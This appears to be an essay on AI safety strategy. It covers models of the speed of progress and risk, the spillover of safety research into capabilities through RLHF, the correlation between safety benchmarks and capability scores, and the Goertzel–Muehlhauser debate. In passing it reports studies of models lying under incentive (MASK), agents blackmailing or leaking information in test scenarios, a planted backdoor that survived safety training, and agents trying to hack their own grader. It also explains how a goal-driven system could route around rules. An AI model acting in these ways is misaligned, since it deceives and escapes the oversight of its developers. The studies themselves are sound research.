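For transition risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that whether faster progress is safer depends on how steeply the annual risk rises with speed. In a simple version of their model with no safety policy, the annual risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power, z. Doubling the speed multiplies the annual risk by 2 to the power z but halves the length of the transition. When z is 1, the two effects cancel, and when z is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk. When z is 2, the annual risk quadruples and the total risk doubles. That could happen if, for instance, haste leaves developers no time to learn from one system before they build the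 next.

They also describe a case that closely resembles what supporters of safety research fear. Technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while protective measures improve at a rate that faster technological progress doesn't increase. In their example, the annual risk at time t is (1 + t)^k / (1 + t)², where the numerator represents the danger of the technology and the denominator represents the protection. If k is 0.5, the chance of survival is about 14%. If faster technological progress raises k to 0.8, the chance falls below 1%, and if k is 1 or more, it is zero.

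The two sides can therefore agree on the mathematics and still disagree about how safety improves. Speed is often protective if safety improves automatically as technology and wealth grow, but dangerous if safety depends on patient research that doesn't get faster when capabilities do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their most optimistic results that governments make ideal trade-offs between safety and consumption, and they acknowledge that bad policy could reverse the conclusion.

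In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a strong argument against a permanent halt to all technology but a much weaker one against slowing a single dangerous technology, because they studied overall growth and agree that favoring protective technologies may reduce risk more.

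### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the basic argument about timing. Suppose safety researchers need to complete 6,000 researcher-years of work before AI systems cross a dangerous threshold. There are 1,000 safety researchers, and 20,000 capability researchers who will reach the threshold in four years. By then the safety researchers will have completed only 4,000 researcher-years, two thirds of what they need.

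If 20,000 capability researchers need four years to reach the threshold, the work takes 80,000 researcher-years. If 1,000 of them move to safety, the remaining 19,000 need about 4.2 years, during which 2,000 people work on safety. If instead nobody moves but capability research runs at half speed, reaching the threshold takes eight years, during which 1,000 people work on safety.

| Plan | Safety researchers | Years to the threshold | Safety work done (researcher-years) |
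|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Move 1,000 people to safety | 2,000 | about 4.2 | about 8,400 |
| Halve the speed of capability work | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |

Either change is more than enough, since moving about 465 people or slowing capability work by a third would suffice. Moving 1,000 people would double the safety field and seems to take little from capability work, because they are only 5% of its researchers.

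The outcome in this model depends on the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers. The safety work done before the threshold equals 80,000 researcher-years multiplied by that ratio, so the ratio, which starts at 5%, has to reach at least 7.5%. If both fields double in size, the threshold arrives in two years instead of four, and the safety researchers have still done only 4,000 researcher-years of work. A company that doubles its safety team is therefore not catching up if it also doubles its capability team.

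### Where the example breaks down

Nobody knows how much safety work is enough. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be 3,000, 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000 researcher-years. With no change, researchers finish in time in one of the four cases. Either reform alone raises that to two, and both together produce about 16,800 researcher-years, which is enough in three. Extra safety research therefore improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it, and researchers need some way to tell when they have done enough. If the alignment problem has no solution, no amount of research will be enough, and the argument becomes one for not crossing the threshold.

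The date of the threshold is just as uncertain. If it is two years away instead of four, neither option provides enough researcher-years, since moving 1,000 people yields about 4,200 and halving the speed yields 4,000.

Diminishing returns affect the two reforms differently. When a field grows quickly, people duplicate one another's work and compete for the same supervisors and computers. If doubling the number of safety researchers multiplies their total output by only 1.4, moving 1,000 people is worth about 5,900 researcher-years, slightly less than the requirement. Slowing capability research avoids this crowding because the same 1,000 people work for longer. But if the easy problems come first and the later ones are much harder, both reforms achieve less than the table shows.

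The newcomers might also be worse at the job. Even if the 1,000 people who move are only half as productive as experienced safety researchers, the total is about 6,300, which is still enough.

A bigger problem with moving people into safety research is that some work can't be split among them. If safety depends on six year-long experiments, each needing the result of the one before, 2,000 researchers with 4.2 years will finish only four, while 1,000 with eight years can finish all six. But if the most important experiments are only possible on systems close to the threshold, slowing down years earlier wastes much of the time.

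So more people and more time are only partly interchangeable. Adding people helps more when the work consists of many separate problems, while adding time helps more when each answer depends on the last. Safety research includes both kinds of work, so the model gives some support to adding a little of both people and time.

### Can anyone set priorities for a field nobody directs?

Companies, universities, governments and individual researchers make their own decisions, often in competition with one another. No one can move 1,000 people or halve the speed of a whole field, as the planner in the model can. So even if all five premises are true, it may be pointless to say what "the field" should do.

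*Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, says the policy can work only if people can foresee the effects of technologies and change their timing. It concludes that both are "sometimes viable". In a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about safety technologies, Sandbrink and colleagues concede that delay may be difficult when a technology is not led by one actor or a few who coordinate.

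This objection is much stronger against a slowdown than against a larger share for safety. Suppose companies that do half of the capability research agree to halve their speed, while the others carry on. Total capability work falls by only a quarter, so capabilities reach the threshold in about 5.3 years. By then the 1,000 safety researchers have completed about 5,300 researcher-years, fewer than the 6,000 they need. If the others speed up to take advantage, or if the companies that slow down are the more careful ones, the result could be worse than no agreement. Competition with China is the most familiar version of this worry.

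Now suppose that 1,000 people move to safety and companies immediately hire 1,000 others to replace them. Capability research doesn't slow down, so the threshold still arrives in four years. By then, the 2,000 safety researchers complete 8,000 researcher-years, slightly fewer than the 8,400 they would have completed without the replacements. Nearly all the benefit comes from the additional safety work and doesn't depend on whether companies replace the people who leave.

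Funders can increase AI safety research without anyone directing the whole field, just as governments and charities can increase cancer research by paying for it, though nobody directs all of medical research. A funder can offer grants, a company can give its safety team more computing power, and a researcher can change jobs, all without permission from the rest of the field. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are skeptical of slowing technology in general, but they accept measures against existential risk that are well targeted and do little to slow broader progress. A larger safety budget can meet that standard more easily than a slowdown can.

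## Can safety research be separated from capability research?

In the model with 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capability researchers, the two groups do different work. But some safety research also makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell, which brings dangerous systems closer. The size of this effect, called spillover, varies enormously between projects. It would probably have to be very large for safety research as a whole to do more harm than good, unless most of the world's preparation for advanced AI happens outside safety research.

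### Training models on human ratings

The best-known example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text from the internet may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. To fix this, developers ask people to compare or rate the model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model so its answers get high predicted ratings.

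Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI as alignment research. He saw it as a basic first step toward supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. His colleagues finished their first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

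RLHF can lower a model's test scores as well as raise them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF, did worse on some standard language tests, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". In another family of models, RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but raised the scores of those with 13 billion and 52 billion.

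The larger spillover was probably commercial. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch because it made the chatbot much more polite, and that ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race to superintelligence. Nielsen calls alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies have their own reasons to pay for it. He thinks this work speeds up dangerous capabilities and leaves other protections, such as preventing the spread of easily made weapons, badly undersupplied.

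Christiano defended the work on RLHF in 2023, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until they have put basic solutions into practice. He also doubted that RLHF mattered much commercially at that point, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its convenient chat interface and to earlier progress that the public hadn't noticed. He thought other developers would eventually have adopted RLHF, so holding it back would have slowed progress at first and made it more abrupt afterwards.

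Christiano made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. One critic replied that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, mostly because of RLHF, and had brought AGI forward by roughly 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks.

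Neither of them could measure this, and they disagreed mainly about what would have happened without RLHF. If other companies would soon have developed something as good, the harm was small, but so was the safety benefit of developing it first, apart from the head start it gave researchers on harder problems. So the defense depends on whether researchers used that head start well.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

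In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models that do well on tests of general ability also do well on tests of safety. If so, a company could train a bigger model, point to its higher safety score, and pass off ordinary capability progress as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing".

They started with 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the models' results on each benchmark to the same average and spread, so that no single test would dominate. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models. This sum is a model's capabilities score. Among 26 chat models, it captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, so a single number summarizes general ability fairly well. For example,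 Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Next, they compared the models' capabilities scores with their results on safety benchmarks, counting a higher result as safer. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100% if the safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, around 0% if the two rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the team counted anything below 40% as low.

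| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
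| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A score's correlation with accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on what it is meant to measure. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score includes an extra term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so both knowledge and calibration improve the score.

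Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. They recommended that designers of new safety tests report how strongly scores correlate with general ability, and that companies claim safety progress only when safety has improved relative to capabilities. They also advised researchers to leave safety problems that fade as models become more capable and work on those that persist or get worse. By that rule, sycophancy deserves more attention than common misconceptions.

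The team went further and called alignment theory, meaning abstract reasoning about the risks of future systems, a counterproductive guide to research. They had found that intuitive arguments often failed to predict which test scores would correlate with capabilities. But the correlations cover only existing tests and models, so they can't show whether a theory about much more capable systems is right.

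The study shows that more capable models often get higher safety scores, but not that safety research makes models more capable. Developers of the most capable models may also do more safety training, which would raise the correlations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for TruthfulQA was 69.7% even among base models, which haven't been trained as chatbots.

### What later measurements found

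Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates honesty from knowledge in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model about a fact in a neutral way to find out what it believed, then put it in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a misleading press statement. They counted a lie when the model's statement contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with correlations of 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

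Later results complicate the second finding. *DeepSight* (2026) reports that open models with more than 30 billion parameters averaged 0.47 for honesty on the same benchmark, against 0.40 for smaller ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that larger open models were not consistently more honest, but that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% for accuracy and 94% for honesty. So a capable model can be honest, and its training probably matters a great deal.

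Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did a similar check for AI agents. They measured models' general knowledge with two standard tests and compared it with their behavior. Models that knew more were better at completing customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 60%. But in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −44% across 21 models. When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −16%, which could easily be chance. Models from different developers differed widely in safety even when their knowledge was similar.

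Capability and safety scores can be negatively correlated even if more capable models don't behave worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might be rated less safe than GPT-2 just because GPT-2 can't help design a weapon. However, behavior seems to be part of the problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, mentions preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

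If safety depends partly on how developers train a model, safety work should achieve something that scaling up does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, supports this. It concludes that capability and safety improvements are only partially correlated, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

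Canale measured how much corrective training models of different sizes need to reach a fixed safety target. In a pilot with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the training needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. The training needed to correct expressed risky attitudes grew roughly as size to the power 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. Both grew more slowly than model size, although the trend steepened among the largest models.

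Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Training removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but otherwise the backdoor survived safety training in four of the five model sizes. The pilot covers only one family of open models and a few risks, so it provides little evidence about the most capable systems, but it fits the other results. Hidden problems need research of their own, even if mistakes that developers can see may become fairly easy to correct as models grow.

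### A test for individual projects

Since overlap varies so much between projects, funders need a way to judge them one by one. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers measure how much a method improves both safety and general capabilities. A method counts as a clear safety advance if it improves safety relative to capabilities. A more cautious test is to look for methods that barely affect capabilities, because capability researchers will supply capability gains anyway.

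One way to separate safety research from capability research is to test whether a method improves safety without also improving general capabilities. Anomaly detection, which means getting a model to notice when an input is unlike anything in its training, is an example. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve anomaly detection without making the classifier more accurate, and these pass the test. Making models more "truthful" by teaching them more facts would fail, while making them more honest about what they already know could pass.

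Some research teams say that because their motives are good, they should advance capabilities themselves and stay ahead of less careful rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep such a lead, and they aren't convinced that it would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety. They give more weight to the worry that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models too early, an effect their two measurements wouldn't detect.

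The measurements could also miss commercial spillover. InstructGPT did worse on some standard benchmarks after RLHF, so by those measures the method would have looked like a safety advance that slightly reduced capability. Yet the same method helped turn language models into a hugely popular product. A better test would also estimate how much a method increases sales and investment, which is much harder to measure than accuracy.

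Safety and capability gains are also hard to compare. If a method raises an honesty score by ten points and a mathematics score by two, there is no natural way to weigh one gain against the other. The test works best when one of the two effects is close to zero.

### Is safety a special case of capability?

Some researchers reject the distinction. Boaz Barak of OpenAI writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities". A system that follows its user's intentions in difficult situations is more capable than one that misunderstands them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and says the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

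Even so, ordinary capability research won't necessarily take care of safety. Leo Gao's forum post *the special case fallacy* offers an analogy. Going to the moon is a special case of getting away from the Earth, and a ladder gets you farther from the Earth, but that is no reason for a space program to build ladders. Similarly, work that makes models better on average may do nothing for the particular abilities that safety requires.

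Gao also argues that the two goals can conflict. Capability researchers mostly improve a model's average performance, while safety often depends on its worst performance, for instance when an attacker looks for an input that makes it fail. Average and worst-case performance both depend on the same limited resources inside the model. A network can store more concepts by letting them overlap, which makes it more capable on average, but attackers can exploit the interference between concepts. In line with this, *Safetywashing* reports that among image classifiers trained to resist attacks, resistance to one standard attack had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy.

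Safety and capability don't always conflict. For example, training on human ratings made some larger models better at standard tests. One reply to Gao's post argued that alignment research should look much more like capability research.

Neither Barak nor OpenAI concludes that safety will come automatically. Barak writes that AI safety "will not be solved on its own", and OpenAI wants safety progress to increase relative to capability progress, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for. Calling safety a capability may be reasonable, but developers still have to decide which capabilities to work on first.

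### How much spillover would make safety research backfire?

The earlier model can include spillover with a few more quantities:

- s is the number of safety researchers.
- c is the number of capability researchers, each of whom does one unit of capability work a year.
- k is the capability work that each safety researcher adds per year. If k is 1, a safety researcher advances capabilities as much as a capability researcher does.
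- g is the preparation each year that needs only time, such as governments passing laws and institutions getting used to AI. It is measured in the work of one safety researcher.
- C is the capability work left before AI systems cross the dangerous threshold.

Capability work proceeds at c + ks units a year, so the threshold is C/(c + ks) years away. Preparation proceeds at s + g units a year. The total preparation done by the threshold is therefore:

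(s + g)C / (c + ks)

Recruiting one more safety researcher increases yearly preparation by the fraction 1/(s + g) and yearly capability work by the fraction k/(c + ks). Total preparation falls only if the second fraction is larger, which requires k(s + g) > c + ks. Subtracting ks from both sides gives kg > c.

With 20,000 capability researchers and g equal to 1,000, recruiting safety researchers backfires only if k exceeds 20, meaning that each one advances capabilities more than 20 times as much as a typical capability researcher. The table shows the effect of doubling the number of safety researchers, with C at 80,000 as before.

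| Spillover per safety researcher (k) | Total preparation with 1,000 safety researchers | Total preparation with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 | about 7,600 | about 10,900 |
| 5 | 6,400 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 40 | about 2,700 | 2,400 |

Spillover can do damage well before it reaches that point. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that safety requires 6,000 researcher-years of research, and that the preparation that comes with time can't replace any of it. Without spillover, 1,500 safety researchers are enough. If k is 5, 2,400 are needed, and if k is 10, 6,000 are needed. Once k reaches about 13, no number of safety researchers is enough, because each one brings the threshold closer too quickly.

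An average k of 20 seems implausible for the whole field, but some individuals may exceed it. If Christiano sped up AI progress by 0.3%, that would equal the work of 60 average researchers in a field of 20,000. In this model, his work would still have been worthwhile if it increased preparation by a larger percentage than it increased capability work. With 1,000 safety researchers and g at 1,000, 0.3% of yearly preparation is 6 units, so he would have had to add more preparation than six average safety researchers. That seems achievable for someone who developed one of the field's main techniques, provided that RLHF made later systems safer.

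The result depends heavily on g. Nielsen thinks institutions, laws and defenses outside the AI companies are crucial and can't keep pace with rapid progress. If time alone adds as much preparation each year as 20,000 safety researchers do, recruiting backfires as soon as k exceeds 1. Someone who agrees with him has good reason to avoid safety work that makes products more attractive, but no reason to avoid work with little spillover.

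The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Investment.** A safety method that makes AI more profitable attracts money, which pays for more capability researchers. An honest estimate of k has to include their work too.
- **Decisions to release a system.** Suppose a company would release a system with a 1% risk of catastrophe but not one with a 3% risk. Research that lowers the risk from 3% to 1% makes the system safer, but people now face a 1% risk from a system that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory.
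- **Help in the other direction.** Some capability research improves safety. If each capability researcher also did a twentieth of a safety researcher's work, that would add 1,000 units of preparation a year, and recruiting would backfire once k exceeded 10 instead of 20.
- **Where the recruits come from.** The formula assumes that they are new to the field. If they leave capability research to join safety, capability research loses their work, and k has to exceed 22 before the move backfires.
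- **Differences between kinds of preparation.** The model adds laws and research together as if one could replace the other.

Funders can also partly choose k. They can't control the average spillover of the whole field, but they can favor research on detecting backdoors over research on making chatbots more pleasant.

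## Why do some builders of AGI say the warnings hinder progress?

Some people who build AI agree that safety matters but refuse to make it a condition for building anything. Goertzel made the fullest early case for this view in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). He wrote it after many readers commented on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought its success would kill everybody. One commenter compared building an AGI that might be unsafe to committing the Holocaust.

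Goertzel's arguments work well against their target, the claim that AGI built without a proof of safety will very probably wipe out humanity. They are much weaker against the case for more safety research, which requires only a serious chance of disaster.

### Four premises and his answers

Goertzel complained that nobody at the Singularity Institute had written the argument down in one place, so he pieced it together himself:

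1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. The system would rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
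4. A hard takeoff that starts from a design without a proof of friendliness will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises, but he doubted most of them. He found the one about random minds plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a feeling of connection with other beings. In the forum discussion of his essay, one reader objected that human psychopaths get by without empathy. Another suggested that even an AI better than people at everything could gain by trading with them, as a rich country does with a poor one. But a superintelligence, unlike a rich country, might take its trading partner apart and build a more productive one from the pieces.

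By 2012 Goertzel had a better answer. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he called the premise about random minds irrelevant because nobody was planning to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it in a caring way as part of society. This plan avoids building a random mind, but a developer who chooses good goals can still make mistakes. One forum reader pointed out that software nearly always has bugs in the parts that programmers haven't specifically tested, and saw no reason why the parts that stop an AGI from killing people would be an exception.

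Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. A forum reader thought he had misdescribed the problem, and that the hard part is getting human values into a machine at all, because programmers tend to underestimate how complicated those values are. This version of the problem is harder to dismiss. Human values have varied a lot, but always among beings with similar brains who depended on one another, and an AGI might not have a brain like ours or depend on us.

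Goertzel thought nobody could estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with much confidence. He considered one very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. If he is right, people will have some warning. He had no strong view on how a takeoff without a proof of friendliness would turn out, and he expected that to depend on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early versions.

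### Possible or likely?

Goertzel's main complaint was that his opponents made a strong claim but defended a weaker one. In the dialogue he recalls that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute told a university class in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. When he rejected that, she said the risk was still above zero, so people should be very careful. He says he had similar exchanges with several others at the institute over the years.

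Goertzel needs only moderate doubts to defeat the claim that extinction is almost certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening and that the resulting system has a 50% chance of wiping people out. The risk of extinction by this route is then 25%, whereas a 95% risk would require both probabilities to be about 97%. But few people would call a 25% chance of extinction acceptable, and Goertzel never argued that the true figure was tiny.

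Not knowing a danger's probability isn't enough to justify unlimited precautions either. One reader in the forum discussion cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who studied extreme outcomes of climate change. Weitzman showed that if people are unsure which probability distribution is correct and average over many, extreme losses can get so much weight that the expected loss is infinite. The writer Jim Manzi replied that, by this reasoning, people who knew nothing should spend all their money on the danger they understood least, and the forum reader gave killer vacuum cleaners as an example.

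The objection is fair, but AGI is quite different from a killer vacuum cleaner because people are trying to build it and there are specific accounts of how it could go wrong. These differences don't provide a probability, but they are a reason to study this danger ahead of the countless others anyone could invent.

### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Goertzel also doubted that the proof his critics demanded was possible. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions about how the world works, and physicists sometimes revise those assumptions. Developers would also have to turn "safe" into a precise goal. A proof that a system will always pursue a goal is useless if they specify the wrong one, and Goertzel considered human values too fuzzy and changeable to write down exactly.

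Another problem is efficiency. Ben Goertzel sketched a system called GOLEM that might provably keep its original goals, but it would need far too much computing power to build. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

Several forum readers accepted much of this. One doubted that a complete proof was feasible, because it would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself. But there are many options between a formal proof and hoping for the best, and this reader wanted researchers to work more rigorously and stop publishing everything. Another said that too little rigor guarantees disaster, but too much guarantees that a less careful team will finish first. A third proposed isolating AGIs of limited intelligence and having them design a safe successor, with people checking the proof. This might be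 safer than refusing to build anything without a proof, because the project would have a better chance of staying ahead of reckless rivals.

Goertzel was still arguing about this in May 2024, when he responded to a paper on guaranteed safe AI with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". He seems to be right that proof of safety is a bad precondition, but most supporters of safety research, including Amodei, don't ask for proof.

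### Build first, then decide

Goertzel wrote that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea must stop building AGI and stop publishing theories of how to build it, and may only search for a provably safe design. He said this was why the institute's researchers did no practical AGI work at the time.

In the full essay, published by IEET, he proposed an alternative in four steps. Researchers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would run experiments to study both the ethics and the thinking of these systems. They would then use the results to develop a theory of intelligence and ethics. Finally, humanity would decide together what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

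Goertzel was open to a pause, but only after the experiments. Yet in the same essay he wrote that the human race would never voluntarily halt technological progress. If that is true, people would go ahead whatever the experiments showed, and his program wouldn't end in a real choice.

Goertzel also argued that avoiding AGI would lead to more deaths, since an advanced AGI could help cure diseases. In a deliberately silly reply to the Holocaust comment, he said that people who refuse to create beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma". He didn't estimate how much sooner the cures would come or how dangerous the AGI is, and the number of lives lost to a delay depends on both.

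He worried much more about malicious people using early AGI for mass destruction than about a hard takeoff. He also granted that someone might take early systems and hastily build a superhuman AGI that did terrible things of its own accord. He insisted that this was different from the Scary Idea, but the difference is small, since the same catastrophe would happen through someone else's carelessness. He also favored publishing research openly, which could make that person's work easier.

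In 2012, Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" destroy humanity. Taken literally, this standard is alarming, because he could carry on with a 40% chance of killing everyone. He presumably didn't mean it so precisely, but his answer shows how much the decision to stop depends on the level of risk a person will accept.

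### What Muehlhauser replied

In March 2012, Muehlhauser conceded that although the Scary Idea was a common view at his institute, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the reasoning.

Some builders of AI still make the same complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world but offer no standard argument for them to answer. The three say the closest thing to one is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

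Muehlhauser made his main argument later that spring, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). It relies on what Bostrom calls convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help an agent achieve almost any aim, such as acquiring resources or protecting its goals from change. An intelligent system makes plans instead of just following fixed rules, so if its developers add a rule that obstructs its goal, a sufficiently capable system will look for a way around it. Muehlhauser gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem. The machine would pursue a solution by whatever means necessary, and its goal includes no requirement to spare people.

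Goertzel objected to the vagueness of Bostrom's claim that these instrumental goals are useful for a "wide range" of aims and situations. He thought this was too weak to show that the AGIs people actually build will adopt them. He would have been more willing to accept that conclusion if the goals were useful for nearly all feasible aims and situations, but he didn't believe they were. He also doubted that a superhuman mind would spend its time optimizing anything. He compared the idea to a dog's view of its owner as an "eating and mating power", which is partly accurate but misses most of what people do.

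Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a highly intelligent system could have a stupid goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel replied that what matters is which combinations are likely in practice. His proposed "Interdependency Thesis" holds that a system's intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He thought a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up with a less idiotic goal. A reader objected that many intelligent people happily devote years to pi.

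Goertzel is right that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being likely. But he offered no evidence that greater intelligence makes goals kinder, and he acknowledged that his confidence was largely intuition. He could rationally defend only the claim that OpenCog might plausibly reach human-level intelligence and might turn out benevolent if people raised it well. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack into their own grader in 2026 fit Muehlhauser's prediction better, since they looked for a way around the task their developers had set, though their behavior didn't show that such systems will generally seek power.

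Goertzel ended by observing that people in a modern democracy can often start a project on a rough intuition, but need an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria to stop someone else's. This is a fair description of how people usually behave, but it's less convincing as a rule for technologies that could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Drug companies, for instance, have to provide evidence of safety before they can sell a new medicine.

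### Is it too early to worry?

A related objection is that the danger is too remote to be worth anyone's time. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, gave the best-known version in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

The comparison holds only if people can solve the problem in time by starting once it is close, which depends on how long the solution takes. Goertzel now expects AGI in about 2029. If he is right, the necessary safety research had to begin in 2014, the year before Ng's remark, if it takes 15 years, but could begin in 2027 if it takes two. A distant danger is therefore a reason to wait only if the solution is quick, or if early work would be useless because nobody knows yet what the dangerous systems will look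 like.

Ng's comparison of fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars is much less convincing now that AI systems help to build their successors. Even Goertzel, who has opposed the warnings for 16 years, sees the early stages of a cycle of AI improving itself.

Ng himself hasn't changed his mind. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng described the warnings of September 2026 as a public relations wave meant to shape regulation, and that he had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. This objection differs from the one about Mars because it concerns motives and plausibility more than timing.

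The argument about timing still has supporters. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious. But it considers reckless expansion in the race to AGI a bigger threat than AGI itself, so someone who shares this view might welcome a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### Goertzel in 2025 and 2026

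Goertzel's basic view has barely changed. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he again accused them of leaping from "we can't rule it out" to "everyone dies". He now thinks fear itself is the greater danger, because it could drive AGI development underground or hand control to a small elite. He also accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but a reader corrected him, noting that their book's claim applies to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

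He offered language models as new evidence that intelligence and values go together, because developers can meaningfully influence a model's behavior through training. This shows that values are partly teachable, which is good news for alignment, but not that intelligence produces good values by itself. Somebody else can use training to make a model behave badly. And in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the agents that knew more didn't behave better.

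In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (September 2026), Goertzel granted that much of what the company heads said was reasonable, including that developers were not being careful enough. He still rejected their remedy, partly because he saw self-interest and elitism mixed with the sincere worry.

Goertzel makes his most detailed argument against a pause in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He argues that a pause is enforceable only if AGI needs huge computing centers that inspectors can find and monitor. He is building a system, Hyperon, to run on ordinary computers around the world with no central owner. If it succeeds, inspectors will have no such center to monitor.

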